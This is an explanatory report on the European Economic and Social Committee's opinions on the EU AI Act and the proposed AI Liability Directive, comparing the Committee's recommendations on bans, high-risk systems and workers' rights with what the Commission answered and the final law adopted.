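# The European Economic and Social Committee's opinions on the AI Act and the AI Liability Directive

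## What the Committee is and how its opinions reach the lawmakers

The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC, or the Committee) is the European Union's advisory body of employers, workers and other civil society organisations. The 1957 Treaties of Rome established it, and most of its work is writing opinions on EU policy and draft laws. In September 2021 it gave its opinion on the proposed AI Act, a set of EU-wide rules for AI systems, which the EU adopted in 2024. In January 2023 it gave its opinion on the proposed AI Liability Directive, which was meant to help people harmed by AI win compensation in court. The European Commission withdrew that proposal in 2025.

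Neither opinion was legally binding. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws of this kind. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where ministers of the member states sit, then amend and adopt them. The Committee has "advisory functions" under Article 300 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), but no vote at any stage.

### Members and groups

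The Committee has 329 members from the 27 member states. The treaty limit is 350 (article reprinted in EESC, 2025). National governments nominate members and the Council appoints them for five years, according to the EESC, whose current term runs until September 2030. Members come from groups such as employers' associations, trade unions, farming and consumer organisations, and disability groups. Under the EESC's *Rules of Procedure and Code of Conduct for members* (2022), anyone who joins a government, a parliament or an EU institution must give up their seat. The organisations that members come from may not give them binding instructions.

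The Committee does almost all its work through three groups: Employers (Group I), Workers (Group II) and Civil Society Organisations (Group III). Members can choose whether to join one. According to the EESC, the presidency rotates among the groups every two and a half years. Under the rules, the groups are to seek consensus with one another, so an opinion is usually a negotiated text, and a large majority for it means that both employers and trade unionists found it tolerable.

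### Why the lawmakers had to ask

Under Article 304 of the treaty (European Union, 2016, consolidated text), Parliament, the Council and the Commission must consult the Committee where the treaties require it. They may also consult it on anything else, and the Committee may issue opinions on its own initiative. Both AI proposals are based on Article 114, which lets the EU align national laws for the sake of the single market. Parliament and the Council can use that power only after consulting the Committee.

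The duty to consult is limited. The institutions may set a deadline of no less than a month, and if it passes without an opinion, they can proceed without one. Consultation is also routine. For the AI Act, the Council's secretariat circulated a one-page notice, the Council of the European Union's *Consultation of the European Economic and Social Committee by the Council* (2021), on 10 June 2021. Delegations had until noon on 15 June to comment, and silence counted as a decision to consult.

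### The two proposals

The Commission's AI Act proposal of April 2021 sorted uses of AI by risk. It banned a few practices outright, such as social scoring of citizens by public authorities. High-risk systems, such as those employers use in hiring, could go on the market only if they met set requirements. Everything else faced light duties or none. The EESC's *KI-Verordnung* (2021), the German text of the AI Act opinion, explains that the Commission would allow a high-risk use if it had some benefit for society and the requirements could reduce the remaining risk.

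The Commission then proposed the AI Liability Directive on 28 September 2022 to address harm after it occurs. It covered fault-based claims, in which a victim must prove that the defendant was at fault, which is hard when the fault lies inside an opaque system. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* describes the proposal's two main tools. Courts would presume that the fault had caused the AI system's harmful behaviour unless the defendant disproved it, and they could order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. The stated aim was to give people harmed by AI the same protection as people harmed by other technologies. On the same day, the Commission proposed a revised Product Liability Directive, which covers strict liability, where the victim need not prove fault.

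By then the Committee had been writing about AI for several years. Its first opinion on the subject, written on its own initiative, dates from 31 May 2017. The rapporteur (the member who drafts an opinion) was Catelijne Muller, a Dutch member of the Workers' Group, who later drafted the AI Act opinion. Robohub's *Artificial intelligence*, an article on a robotics news site, lists the 2017 opinion's eleven areas of concern, from privacy and employment to warfare and superintelligence. It also quotes Muller on "human-in-command", the principle the Committee has repeated ever since: "People can and must decide whether, when and how AI is used". The Committee then wrote opinions on three Commission papers. In *Artificial intelligence for Europe (communication)*, its opinion on the Commission's AI strategy, the EESC offered to help review EU liability law. In 2019 it called for clear rules on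 which person or company is responsible for unlawful uses of AI, and in 2020 it commented on the Commission's White Paper, the forerunner of the AI Act.

### From referral to reply

The AI Act opinion followed the usual procedure. Parliament referred the proposal to the Committee on 7 June 2021, and the Council did so on 15 June. The file went to the section for the single market, production and consumption (hence the file code INT), one of the Committee's standing subject committees. A rapporteur drafts the text, normally with a study group of members from the Committee's three groups, and can call on outside advisers. The section voted on the draft by Muller, the rapporteur, on 2 September, and the plenary, the assembly of all members, adopted it on 22 September. Only the plenary can adopt opinions, because the rules bar it from delegating that power.

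The Committee then sends the text, with a record of the proceedings, to Parliament, the Council and the Commission within days. Publication in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette, takes much longer. The AI Act opinion appeared there three months after the vote.

The last step is the follow-up report, in which the Commission answers the opinions of one plenary session. The European Commission's report on the September 2021 session covers twenty opinions, two of them left over from earlier sessions, with the AI Act as item 19. The left column lists the points of each opinion "considered essential", and the right column gives the Commission's position. In some replies the Commission does little more than agree. In others it refuses and explains why. For example, when the Committee asked for an "intelligent evaluation matrix" to model the effects of amendments, the Commission answered that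 this would largely duplicate modelling it already did. The report is limited as evidence of what became of the advice, because Parliament and the Council are by then rewriting the proposal that the Commission is replying about. The Committee's bureau, its steering body, also reviews what has happened to past opinions every six months.

The Committee used a shorter procedure for the liability proposal. It appointed a rapporteur-general, Wautier Robyns de Schneidauer, who took the draft straight to the plenary without a section vote. It handled the product liability proposal in the same way. The EESC's *Revision of the Product Liability Directive* (2023) dates the bureau's decision to 20 September 2022, eight days before the Commission published either proposal. The EESC's *Opinia Europejskiego Komitetu Ekonomiczno-Społecznego* (2023), the Polish Official Journal version of the liability opinion,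 gives the date as 20 September 2023. That is eight months after the vote, so it is presumably a misprint for 2022.

The liability opinion took the shorter route, without a section vote, but still took 110 days from Parliament's referral to the plenary vote. The AI Act opinion took 107 days, a period that included a section vote and the month of August. The full procedure can be much faster. The EESC's *Apply AI Strategy* (2026), an opinion on a later Commission plan, went from referral through section to plenary in 57 days.

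| | AI Act opinion | Liability opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal | COM(2021) 206 | COM(2022) 496 |
| Referral by Parliament | 7 June 2021 | 6 October 2022 |
| Referral by the Council | 15 June 2021 | 14 October 2022 |
| Drafted by | Catelijne Muller (Workers' Group), rapporteur | Wautier Robyns de Schneidauer, rapporteur-general |
| Section vote | 2 September 2021 | none |
| Plenary vote | 22 September 2021 (session 563) | 24 January 2023 (session 575) |
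| For / against / abstentions | 225 / 3 / 6 | 154 / 1 / 0 |
| Committee file number | INT/940 | INT/1001 (likely, unconfirmed) |
| Committee document number | EESC-2021-02482 | unconfirmed |
| Official Journal | C 517, 22.12.2021, p. 61 | C 140, 21.4.2023, p. 28 |

Parliament's file page and the timeline on the EESC's *Artificial intelligence liability directive* page date the liability opinion 25 January 2023, but the Official Journal text gives 24 January. The product liability opinion from the same plenary also has 24 January above the president's signature, so that is the better date. The Official Journal doesn't give a file number for the liability opinion. INT/1001 is a guess based on the product liability opinion's number, INT/1002.

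Both votes were close to unanimous, though members holding fewer than half of the Committee's 329 seats voted on the liability opinion. *EESC Employers' Group Lodges Counter-Opinion*, from the Bulgarian employers' association BIA, describes a much more divided vote on an opinion about "pro-worker AI". The Employers' Group opposed that opinion and proposed its own text, which lost by 112 votes to 136, with 11 abstentions. Because the text had won at least a third of the votes, the Committee had to append it to the opinion. By contrast, only three members voted against the AI Act opinion, which a trade unionist drafted.

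### Telling a match from an influence

A recommendation counts as taken up if the adopted law contains what the Committee asked for, whether or not the Committee influenced it. Checking this means comparing the Commission's proposal, the opinion and the final law. The proposal is needed because the Committee also praised clauses that were already in it, and keeping such a clause doesn't show that the advice changed anything.

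Showing that the Committee caused a match is usually harder than finding one. Good evidence would be an amendment that cites the opinion or copies wording found nowhere else, or a negotiator's account of where an idea came from. The AI Act opinion's influence is easier to trace than most because the opinion proposes replacement text for some articles. Timing alone proves little, because the Committee was one of many advisers. On 21 June 2021, three months before the plenary vote, the EU's data protection authorities jointly called for a general ban on AI that recognises human features in public spaces, and the Committee cited their call when it made a similar demand. Any such ban in the final law could have come as much from them as from the Committee.

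A bare citation is also weak evidence. A draft report on AI from the European Parliament (2021) lists the Committee's 2017 opinion in its preamble, along with texts from UNESCO, the OECD and the G20. This shows only that somebody in Parliament knew the opinion existed.

The political scientists Hönnige and Panke (2013), in *The Committee of the Regions and the European Economic and Social Committee*, examined how influential the EU's two consultative committees are (the other represents regions and cities). In a later article (2016), they studied whether lawmakers know what the committees propose. They looked at two files, the European Citizens' Initiative and the opening of the postal market to competition, and found awareness "overall rather limited". Lawmakers do not always read the opinions. Awareness rose when a committee promoted its position from early on, through seminars, hearings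 and extra briefing material, instead of just submitting the text.

In a related project described by the Freie Universität Berlin, researchers modelled the committees as offering information in exchange for influence. They derived hypotheses about supply and demand from this model and tested them with a mix of methods. They found that the committees were most likely to have influence when their advice was quick and showed expertise, and when lawmakers could still change their positions.

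Two case studies cannot show how often the Committee's advice becomes law, and neither concerned AI, but the research does offer conditions against which to assess the AI opinions. The AI Act opinion does well on speed, since it arrived more than a year before either Parliament or the Council had settled its position. The Committee has also shaped EU policy before. The University of Portsmouth's teaching page *Added Value and Struggle for Survival* repeats the jibe that the Committee is "yet another EU lobby group" but credits one of its reports with feeding into the EU's Social Charter of 1989.

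### The summit of November 2021

The Committee also promoted its opinion on the AI Act early, which Hönnige and Panke found to matter. On 8 November 2021, less than seven weeks after the plenary vote, it held a summit on the proposal with Parliament. The fullest account of the summit is the Committee's own *Protect workers, support small businesses and safeguard fundamental rights in AI legislation*.

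The morning session took place at the Committee's offices in Brussels. Muller and Marie-Françoise Gondard-Argenti, the rapporteur for a companion opinion on the Commission's AI investment plan, put the concerns of workers and small businesses to Lucilla Sioli, the Commission's director for digital industry. Muller warned that a list of permitted high-risk uses could normalise AI that society was not ready for, above all in the courts. Brando Benifei, Parliament's rapporteur on the AI Act, was on the same panel. Other panels covered AI in the workplace and biometric identification.

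In the afternoon the participants moved to Parliament to meet members of national parliaments. Christa Schweng, then the Committee's president, appeared there with Dita Charanzová, a vice-president of Parliament, and Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's executive vice-president. Schweng asked for human-directed AI, a ban on biometric identification in public spaces, a way for people to seek redress, and a role for employers' organisations and trade unions in governing the technology. The Committee reports that many of the national parliamentarians echoed its views.

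The Committee had early access to Benifei, who would later help steer the AI Act through Parliament. At the summit he argued for stronger protection of fundamental rights, as the Committee did, but nothing in the account suggests that he took this position from the Committee.

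## What the AI Act should cover and forbid

The Committee wanted the AI Act to cover more systems and ban more practices than the Commission had proposed. Parliament and the Council adopted the Act as Regulation 2024/1689 and renumbered much of it. For example, the proposal's Annex IX became Annex X, and its Article 83 on older systems became Article 111.

### The definition of AI

The Act doesn't apply to a system that falls outside its definition of AI. Article 3 of the proposal, as Stanford HAI's *The European Commission's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) quotes it, covered "software that is developed with one or more of the techniques" listed in Annex I. The software also had to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, for objectives that people had set.

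The Committee asked for the deletion of the list in Annex I, reporting that AI scientists didn't regard some of the examples as AI and found important techniques missing. It proposed defining AI without the list, as software that can "in an automated manner" generate such outputs for human-defined objectives. The Commission refused, saying that the list was necessary for legal certainty and that it could keep the list current through delegated acts, which are changes the Commission makes itself under powers granted by the law.

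The lawmakers dropped the list, and Annex I of the adopted Act lists EU product laws instead. But they did not use the Committee's wording. The adopted definition, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 111*, describes a "machine-based system" that operates with varying levels of autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs".

The requirement to infer makes this definition narrower than the Committee's. A payroll program that applies fixed tax rules would arguably have counted as AI under the Committee's text, because it produces results automatically for a goal that people set. Recital 12, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, excludes systems that only execute rules written by people (Council of the European Union, 2024). It also lists machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches as techniques that enable inference, so a little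 of the old list remains as guidance. Under the recital, the definition should align closely with the work of international organisations. This was more the Commission's argument than the Committee's, since the Commission had based its own definition largely on the OECD's.

### Systems already in use

The proposal exempted high-risk systems that were already on the market when the rules began to apply, unless their design or purpose later changed significantly. The Committee wanted these "legacy AI systems" included. It feared that companies would otherwise rush prohibited, high-risk and medium-risk systems into use before the deadline.

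The Commission replied that retroactive rules would disrupt the market, be disproportionate and, in many cases, be "technically impossible for providers and users to handle". The Commission gave no example, but one plausible case is a system whose developer never kept the records that the Act requires. The Commission also pointed out that the bans and transparency duties would apply to both old and new systems. That answered much of the Committee's concern, but the gap remained for old high-risk systems.

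Most of that gap remains. Under the current text of *Article 111* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), a high-risk system already on the market before the high-risk rules apply has to comply only if its design changes significantly after that date. The clause no longer mentions a change of purpose. The 2026 amendment also widened the gap by postponing the date.

The lawmakers did apply some duties retroactively. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the systems are old and unchanged. Providers of general-purpose AI models, which can serve many different uses, have until 2 August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. The lawmakers mostly exempted older systems in private use.

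The Committee also wanted the Act to cover AI components of the EU's large databases for borders, policing and justice, such as the Schengen Information System. The Commission answered that the Act already covered high-risk components. It said the exemption applied only to systems already in service three years after the rules began to apply, and that any substantial later change would end it. The adopted Article 111 meets the Committee's request by replacing this exemption with a deadline. Components that enter service before 2 August 2027 must comply by 31 December 2030, nine years after the request.

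### Manipulation and exploitation

Article 5 of the Act lists the banned practices. The Committee agreed that the practices in the proposal's list had no social benefit, but it found some of the wording unclear and easy to get around.

One proposed ban covered AI systems that use subliminal techniques to distort someone's behaviour in a way likely to cause physical or psychological harm. Such techniques influence people without their noticing. Margrethe Vestager's example, reported in the Law Society of Ireland's *EU to ban unacceptable 'subliminal' AI systems* (2021), is a toy with a voice assistant that manipulates a child into doing something dangerous. ALLAI, a Dutch organisation co-founded by the opinion's rapporteur, Muller, found in *AIA in-depth #2* that the ban was limited to "a very rare and narrow set of practices".

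The Committee argued for widening the ban on subliminal techniques because they can do kinds of harm it did not cover, such as changing how people vote. It also argued that AI is often used to choose whom to target, while the technique itself may involve no AI. Its replacement text dropped the subliminal condition and would have banned any AI system used to "materially distort a person's behaviour" in a way likely to harm fundamental rights, including health and safety, or democracy and the rule of law.

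The Commission wanted to keep the ban narrow, so that it would cover only the most severe harms and companies would know what was forbidden. It said the ban already covered hidden micro-targeting in which the AI only picks the target. It left other harms to existing law, such as the EU directive on unfair commercial practices.

The adopted clause, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces with the rest of Article 5, is wider than the proposal in three ways:

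- It covers "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" as well as subliminal ones.
- A distorting effect is enough, even if nobody intended it.
- The harm no longer has to be physical or psychological. Recital 29 mentions financial interests too.

But the harm must now be "significant", and the technique must appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision. The Act still allows ordinary lawful advertising and manipulation that does little harm.

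The clause does not mention democracy or the rule of law. A covert AI campaign that shifted votes would violate it only if the campaign also caused significant harm to a person or group, and the Act does not specify whether a distorted vote counts as such harm. It is therefore unclear whether the clause bans this kind of campaign, which the Committee used as an example to justify its amendment.

The new wording probably didn't come from the opinion. The Committee's amendment contains neither the phrase about deceptive techniques nor the one about significant harm. Both already appear in Taylor Wessing's *AI Act* (2023), a law firm's sheet from when Parliament was working on the text.

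The related ban on exploiting people's vulnerabilities changed in a similar way. The Committee asked for it to cover harm to fundamental rights, and the Commission refused for the same reasons. The adopted clause requires significant harm of any kind. The proposal had mentioned only vulnerability due to age or disability, but the adopted clause also protects people who are vulnerable because of their social or economic situation, such as those in extreme poverty. The Committee hadn't asked for this addition, which came from the Council's version of the Act.

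### Social scoring

The Committee wanted the ban on social scoring, the rating of people by their behaviour or personality, to apply to everyone, not just public authorities. It argued that if private scoring stayed legal, the practice could spread to many areas, including the workplace. Its press release on the opinion, *AI in Europe*, gives the example of scoring people to decide who can have a loan or a mortgage.

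The Commission defended the limit. Public authorities have unusual power over people, it said, and their scoring systems often affect the entire population.

The adopted ban on social scoring covers private actors, as the Committee wanted. The clause doesn't specify who does the scoring, and recital 31 refers to "public or private actors". This is the clearest match between the opinion and Article 5, but others wanted the same thing. In June 2021, the data protection authorities had asked for a ban on every kind of social scoring. The Council's position, which European Sources Online dates to 6 December 2022, also extended the ban to private actors. That position, a ministerial text backed by a vote, explains the change more directly than an advisory opinion does.

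The Committee also wanted a clearer line between social scoring and fair evaluation. Muller suggested that scoring crosses the line when the information used "is not reasonably relevant or proportionate" to the assessment. The adopted text instead keeps the original proposal's two tests, which resemble hers. A score is illegal if it leads to bad treatment in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or to bad treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour. A bank can still use AI to judge whether an applicant will repay a loan, but it may break the ban if it marks the applicant down for unrelated social behaviour.

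### Biometric recognition

The proposal banned facial recognition only when the police used it to identify people remotely, in real time and in publicly accessible spaces, and even then it allowed exceptions. It classed other remote identification as high-risk. Systems that read emotions or sort people by their biometric features mostly had to meet only transparency duties.

The Committee argued that the proposed AI Act would allow anyone to assess people's emotions constantly and anywhere. It called emotion recognition systems extremely invasive and said they had no sound scientific basis. The four bans it demanded went much further than the clauses that were adopted.

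| What the Committee wanted to ban | What Article 5 bans | What stays outside the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Automated biometric recognition in public and private spaces, except to authenticate people in specific cases | Real-time remote identification by police in publicly accessible spaces, with three exceptions (point h) | Identification from older footage; remote identification by shops and other private bodies |
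| Automated recognition of behavioural signals in the same spaces | No general ban | Most analysis of gait, posture or voice |
| Biometric sorting by ethnicity, gender, political or sexual orientation, or other protected grounds | Sorting individuals to infer race, political opinions, trade union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation (point g) | Sorting by sex, age or disability; labelling of lawfully acquired biometric data |
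| Inferring emotions, behaviour, intent or traits, except in cases such as some health uses | Inferring emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons (point f) | Emotion recognition in shops, in the street or by police |

The Commission relied heavily on the fact that practices outside Article 5 may still break other laws. It replied that the General Data Protection Regulation already prohibits, in principle, the use of biometric data for identification outside law enforcement. That is a fair answer on facial recognition in shops, but not on emotion recognition, which need not identify anyone. The Commission argued that emotion recognition could be useful, for example to blind people or people with autism. It also defended biometric sorting as useful, for example to check the age of video gamers.

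The three police exceptions are:

- searches for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- specific, imminent threats to life and threats of terrorist attack
- finding suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

A court or an independent authority must approve each use in advance. In urgent cases the police may start first and request approval within 24 hours. If approval is refused, they must stop and delete the data. The exceptions apply only where national law allows them, so a member state can ban real-time police use completely.

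The Act did address one of the Committee's complaints, that the proposed ban left out "near" recognition, meaning identification after a short delay. Under Recital 17, minor delays should not be a way around the rules on real-time use. Under Recital 19, shops, stadiums and theatres count as publicly accessible whoever owns them, but workplaces, prisons and border control areas do not.

Most of these demands were already in the joint opinion of the European Data Protection Board, made up of the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions. Besides the general ban on recognition in public spaces, the two bodies wanted to ban biometric sorting by protected traits, and emotion recognition outside some health uses. The Committee's main addition was to extend the ban on recognition to privately accessible spaces.

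Parliament had more power than the Committee to act on such demands. Its position of 14 June 2023 would have banned real-time identification in publicly accessible spaces, without the exceptions for police. It would also have banned emotion recognition by police and border authorities, at work and in education. The final text is a compromise between Parliament and the Council, so it can't show how much weight the Committee's version of these demands carried.

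### An example: a shop that reads faces

A shop could use cameras to estimate from people's faces whether they are happy, bored or angry. It could point the cameras at customers to see which displays work, or at staff to check that they seem cheerful.

The 2021 proposal would have allowed both uses, but the shop would have had to tell people about the system. If the shop used the results to evaluate its staff, the system would also have been high-risk and subject to further requirements.

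The EESC would have banned shops from using emotion recognition for sales or staff management. It named shops and workplaces among the places where it feared the technology would spread, and these uses would hardly fit an exception meant for cases such as patient care.

Under the adopted Act, the shop may not read its employees' emotions except for medical or safety reasons, but it may read its customers' emotions if it tells them and complies with data protection law. Emotion recognition systems are now also on the high-risk list, as an annex in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) confirms, though the requirements for them do not apply until December 2027.

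The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) make the same distinction between staff and customers. They treat a supermarket's tracking of its employees' emotions as prohibited, but not a call centre's tracking of its customers' emotions. The definition of emotion recognition also excludes some systems that employers might use. Under recital 18, pain and fatigue are physical states, not emotions, so the ban does not cover a system that detects a tired driver. It also does not cover software that only detects a smile, as long as nobody uses it to infer what the person feels.

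### Predicting crime

The proposal allowed police and border authorities to use AI to assess the risk that a person would commit a crime or threaten security, as long as the system met the high-risk requirements. The Committee saw this as a threat to the presumption of innocence, the right of defence and the right to asylum. It argued that such systems look for correlations with other cases. A person can therefore come under suspicion without any evidence of wrongdoing, because they have the same address, income level, nationality or type of friends as people with convictions.

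The Commission replied briefly that the proposal recognised these risks and classified the systems as high-risk for that reason. This doesn't answer the objection, because even if better data and documentation made the correlations more accurate, people would still come under suspicion because of what others had done.

Unlike the proposal, the adopted Act bans using AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on their personality traits. The reasoning is close to the Committee's, but the word "solely" limits the ban considerably. Police may still use a system that combines a profile with other evidence, and they may use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. The ban does not cover assessments of migrants and asylum seekers that don't predict crime.

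The Committee had criticised these systems but had not proposed a ban or replacement text. Parliament proposed a ban in its 2023 position, so it is the more likely source of the clause.

### The bans since 2025

The bans in Article 5 have applied since 2 February 2025. The Commission published its guidelines on them two days later, but these are not binding, according to *Prohibited practices* by the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator. Authorities have been able to enforce the bans since August 2025. About a year after the bans took effect, no authority had announced enforcement action under them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The limits of terms such as "significant harm" and "solely" were therefore still untested.

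In July 2026, lawmakers added two bans without changing the existing ones. One covers AI systems that generate realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material. A provider can break these bans without intending such uses if its system foreseeably and repeatably produces the material and it lacks reasonable safeguards. The new bans took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). The Committee's 2021 opinion did not mention sexual images. The European Union said it made the change because AI systems that generate them had spread since the Act was adopted.

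## High-risk systems, workers and complaints

The EESC's most basic objection to the AI Act proposal concerned Annex III, the list of high-risk uses. The list included AI that ranks job applicants, assesses students or helps judges research the law. The Committee feared that the list would make such uses look legitimate and normal, even though some were still controversial and had doubtful benefits or none. It also doubted that the high-risk requirements would always remove the harm. For example, a system that monitors workers could have good data, full documentation and a human overseer and still discourage them from striking.

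The Committee wanted a rule for systems whose risks the requirements could not reduce enough, whether this was clear from the start or emerged during the conformity assessment, which checks whether a system meets the requirements. The European Commission replied that other laws, such as those on data protection and discrimination, still applied to anyone using AI. It expected the Act to make those laws easier to enforce, because high-risk systems would have to be transparent and traceable.

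The lawmakers did not add the rule. Article 82 of the adopted Act comes closest. If an authority finds that a compliant system still endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must order the company to remove the risk. But the proposal already had a similar clause, and Article 82 helps only once someone has noticed the danger. The lawmakers did add a fundamental rights impact assessment, which public bodies and some private companies must carry out before they first use certain high-risk systems. They must describe the risks, but the assessment doesn't oblige them to give up a use that is too risky. Most private employers don't have to carry out an assessment.

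Online exam surveillance illustrates the Committee's worry. The Committee called software that watches students for signs of cheating highly invasive and poorly supported by science. Lawmakers then put such software on the high-risk list. Its providers will have to meet the requirements, but a university could also take the listing as a sign that the EU accepts the practice. Under Recital 63, a high-risk label doesn't make a use lawful under other laws, and the proposal already contained a similar warning.

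The Committee also wanted to add five requirements from the 2019 ethics guidelines of the Commission's expert group on AI: human agency, privacy, fairness, explainability, and social and environmental well-being. The lawmakers mentioned the guidelines' principles in a recital and described them as non-binding. A few related duties are binding, such as detecting and reducing bias in training data.

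The Committee wanted the high-risk rules for AI in products to cover more than "safety components", whose failure can endanger people or property. One of its examples was an AI thermostat that controls a boiler. The Commission thought its definition of a safety component was broad enough, but lawmakers narrowed it in 2026. Under the amendment, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or similar purposes no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

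The Committee had more success with its requests to lengthen the list.

| What the Committee wanted | What the Commission replied | What the adopted Act contains |
|---|---|---|
| AI that runs telecom and internet infrastructure, not only safety components | It could add this later | Critical digital infrastructure, but only safety components |
| AI that decides who is eligible for essential private services | It had too little evidence of high risk beyond credit scoring | Credit scoring, plus risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance |
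| Attention to AI in elections and other democratic processes | It could add this later | AI intended to influence elections, referendums or how people vote |
| Compulsory regular exchanges between the AI Board and wider society, including social partners | The Board could already hold such exchanges | An advisory forum with civil society members, which meets at least twice a year |

The opinion need not have caused these additions. The Council's 2022 position already included digital infrastructure and insurance, and Parliament's 2023 position included elections.

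### Telling workers and consulting them

The Committee wanted workers and the social partners (trade unions and employers' organisations) to take part in decisions on developing, buying and using AI at work. It also warned that the high-risk list could conflict with national labour laws and collective agreements, for example on unfair dismissal. An EU regulation takes precedence over national law, so an employer might have argued that a system meeting the Act's requirements was lawful even where national rules were stricter.

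The Commission replied that the AI Act was mainly a law for the single market. The Act would make AI systems safe but would not prescribe whether or how employers could use them. For workers' rights, the Commission pointed to its proposed directive on platform work, which covers people who find work through apps, such as delivery riders.

Article 2(11) of the adopted Act largely removes the conflict that the Committee feared. It allows the EU and its member states to keep or introduce laws that give workers more protection when employers use AI, and to allow collective agreements that do the same. Parliament had proposed a similar clause in 2023.

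The Act gives workers much less say than the Committee wanted. Under Article 26(7), an employer must inform the affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. The employer doesn't have to consult them, and can inform them after buying the system.

EU labour law treats information and consultation as separate rights. Under a 2002 directive, an employer informs workers' representatives by giving them the facts they need to examine a matter. To consult them, it must also discuss the matter with them and give reasons for its response to their opinion. Consultation gives workers a chance to change the employer's plan, but they can't veto it.

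Parliament's 2023 position would have required employers to consult workers' representatives and seek an agreement with them before using a high-risk system. The final text kept only the duty to inform. Recital 92 leaves consultation duties under other laws intact, but the 2002 directive covers only companies with at least 50 employees or establishments with at least 20, depending on which threshold the member state chose. If a company with 15 employees introduces software that rates their work, the AI Act will require it to tell them, but neither the Act nor the directive will require it to consult them. National law may still do so.

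### Protecting the people who oversee AI

The Committee pointed out that the person who oversees an AI system at work is usually an employee too. It wanted these overseers to receive training. It also wanted them to have protection, because they may be afraid to ignore the system's output even when they are allowed to. For example, a recruiter who keeps rejecting the candidates the software ranks highest may fear demotion or dismissal.

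The Commission agreed about training but said protection belonged in labour law. The adopted Act follows the same division. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that a person can disregard or reverse their output. Article 26(2) requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The proposal had mentioned training and authority only in a recital, so the Committee got a firmer duty on that point.

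The Act doesn't protect an overseer from punishment for overriding the system. It extends the EU's whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act, but overriding a bad recommendation isn't reporting a breach.

The Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, bars platforms from dismissing, disciplining or otherwise penalising the people who oversee automated systems for doing their job, which includes overriding automated decisions. It also extends consultation to decisions to introduce or substantially change automated monitoring or decision-making systems. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. The rules meet much of what the Committee asked for, but they cover only digital labour platforms, not a warehouse or bank that uses similar software on its ordinary staff.

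Another training duty has become weaker. Article 4 originally required companies to do their best to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it sufficiently. In November 2025 the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed replacing this with a duty on the Commission and the member states to promote such knowledge. The lawmakers kept a duty on companies but softened it. Companies must now take measures to "support the development" of their staff's AI literacy, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level. The lawmakers made this change because, according to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a strict duty didn't suit every company and burdened smaller ones. The separate training requirement for people who oversee high-risk systems remains.

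### Decisions reserved for people

The Committee criticised the proposal for assuming that AI could largely take over human decisions once it met the requirements. In line with its human-in-command principle, it wanted the Act to reserve for people certain decisions that have a moral side and legal or social consequences. It named justice, policing, social services, health care, housing, finance, employment and education.

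This would have gone further than human oversight, because a person must make any decision that the law reserves for people. With oversight alone, the system's output may become the decision if the overseer doesn't intervene.

The Commission answered that rules of this kind normally come from the law of each field, and gave the example of courts, where only a judge can give a judgment. It didn't show that similar rules exist for housing or social services. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects on people, but allows exceptions, such as when a person gives explicit consent.

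The adopted Act contains no list of decisions reserved for humans. Recital 61 states that the final decision in court must remain a human one, but recitals don't create duties by themselves. One binding rule comes close to the Committee's idea. Before anyone acts on a match from a remote biometric identification system, at least two competent people must separately confirm it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. The Platform Work Directive goes further in its own field by requiring a human to decide whether to suspend or dismiss a platform worker.

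### Who checks the systems

The proposal let most providers of systems listed in Annex III carry out their own conformity assessment. The Committee wanted independent assessment of every high-risk system, because it feared that providers would reduce complex requirements to a checklist of yes-or-no answers.

The Commission supported self-assessment because compulsory outside checks for everyone could be disproportionate or even counterproductive while notified bodies, the independent organisations that would do the checks, were still building up their capacity. Its other reasons were that authorities could check systems later, that a public database would list them, and that the Commission could require outside assessment for more systems if experience showed a need.

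In answer to a separate request for help for small organisations, the Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost developers €6,000 to €7,000 per system, or 4% to 5% of the average cost of an AI system. This excludes outside assessment. In the proposal's explanatory memorandum, the Commission estimated that verification would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. On these estimates, an outside check could cost as much as meeting the requirements but would still be a small share of the price of a typical system, so capacity was a stronger argument for self-assessment than cost.

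Article 43 of the adopted Act keeps the Commission's approach. Providers assess their own systems in seven of the eight areas of Annex III, including employment, education and policing. In the eighth, biometrics, a provider may do so only if it has fully applied official technical standards or common specifications. Otherwise a notified body must assess the system. AI in regulated products goes through the checks that already exist for those products. The 2026 amendment makes clear that a manufacturer doesn't need an outside check merely because its product contains high-risk AI.

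The Commission can still meet the Committee's request without a new law by extending outside assessment to the other seven areas. For now, a provider of hiring software can decide for itself that the software complies.

### Complaints and explanations

The proposal included no complaints procedure for citizens and organisations harmed by AI, and the Committee wanted one covering any AI system within the Act's scope. The Commission replied that existing laws on discrimination, consumer protection and data protection already offered remedies, and that authorities could use the Act to obtain information about a system. It also promised new rules on civil liability, which it proposed in 2022.

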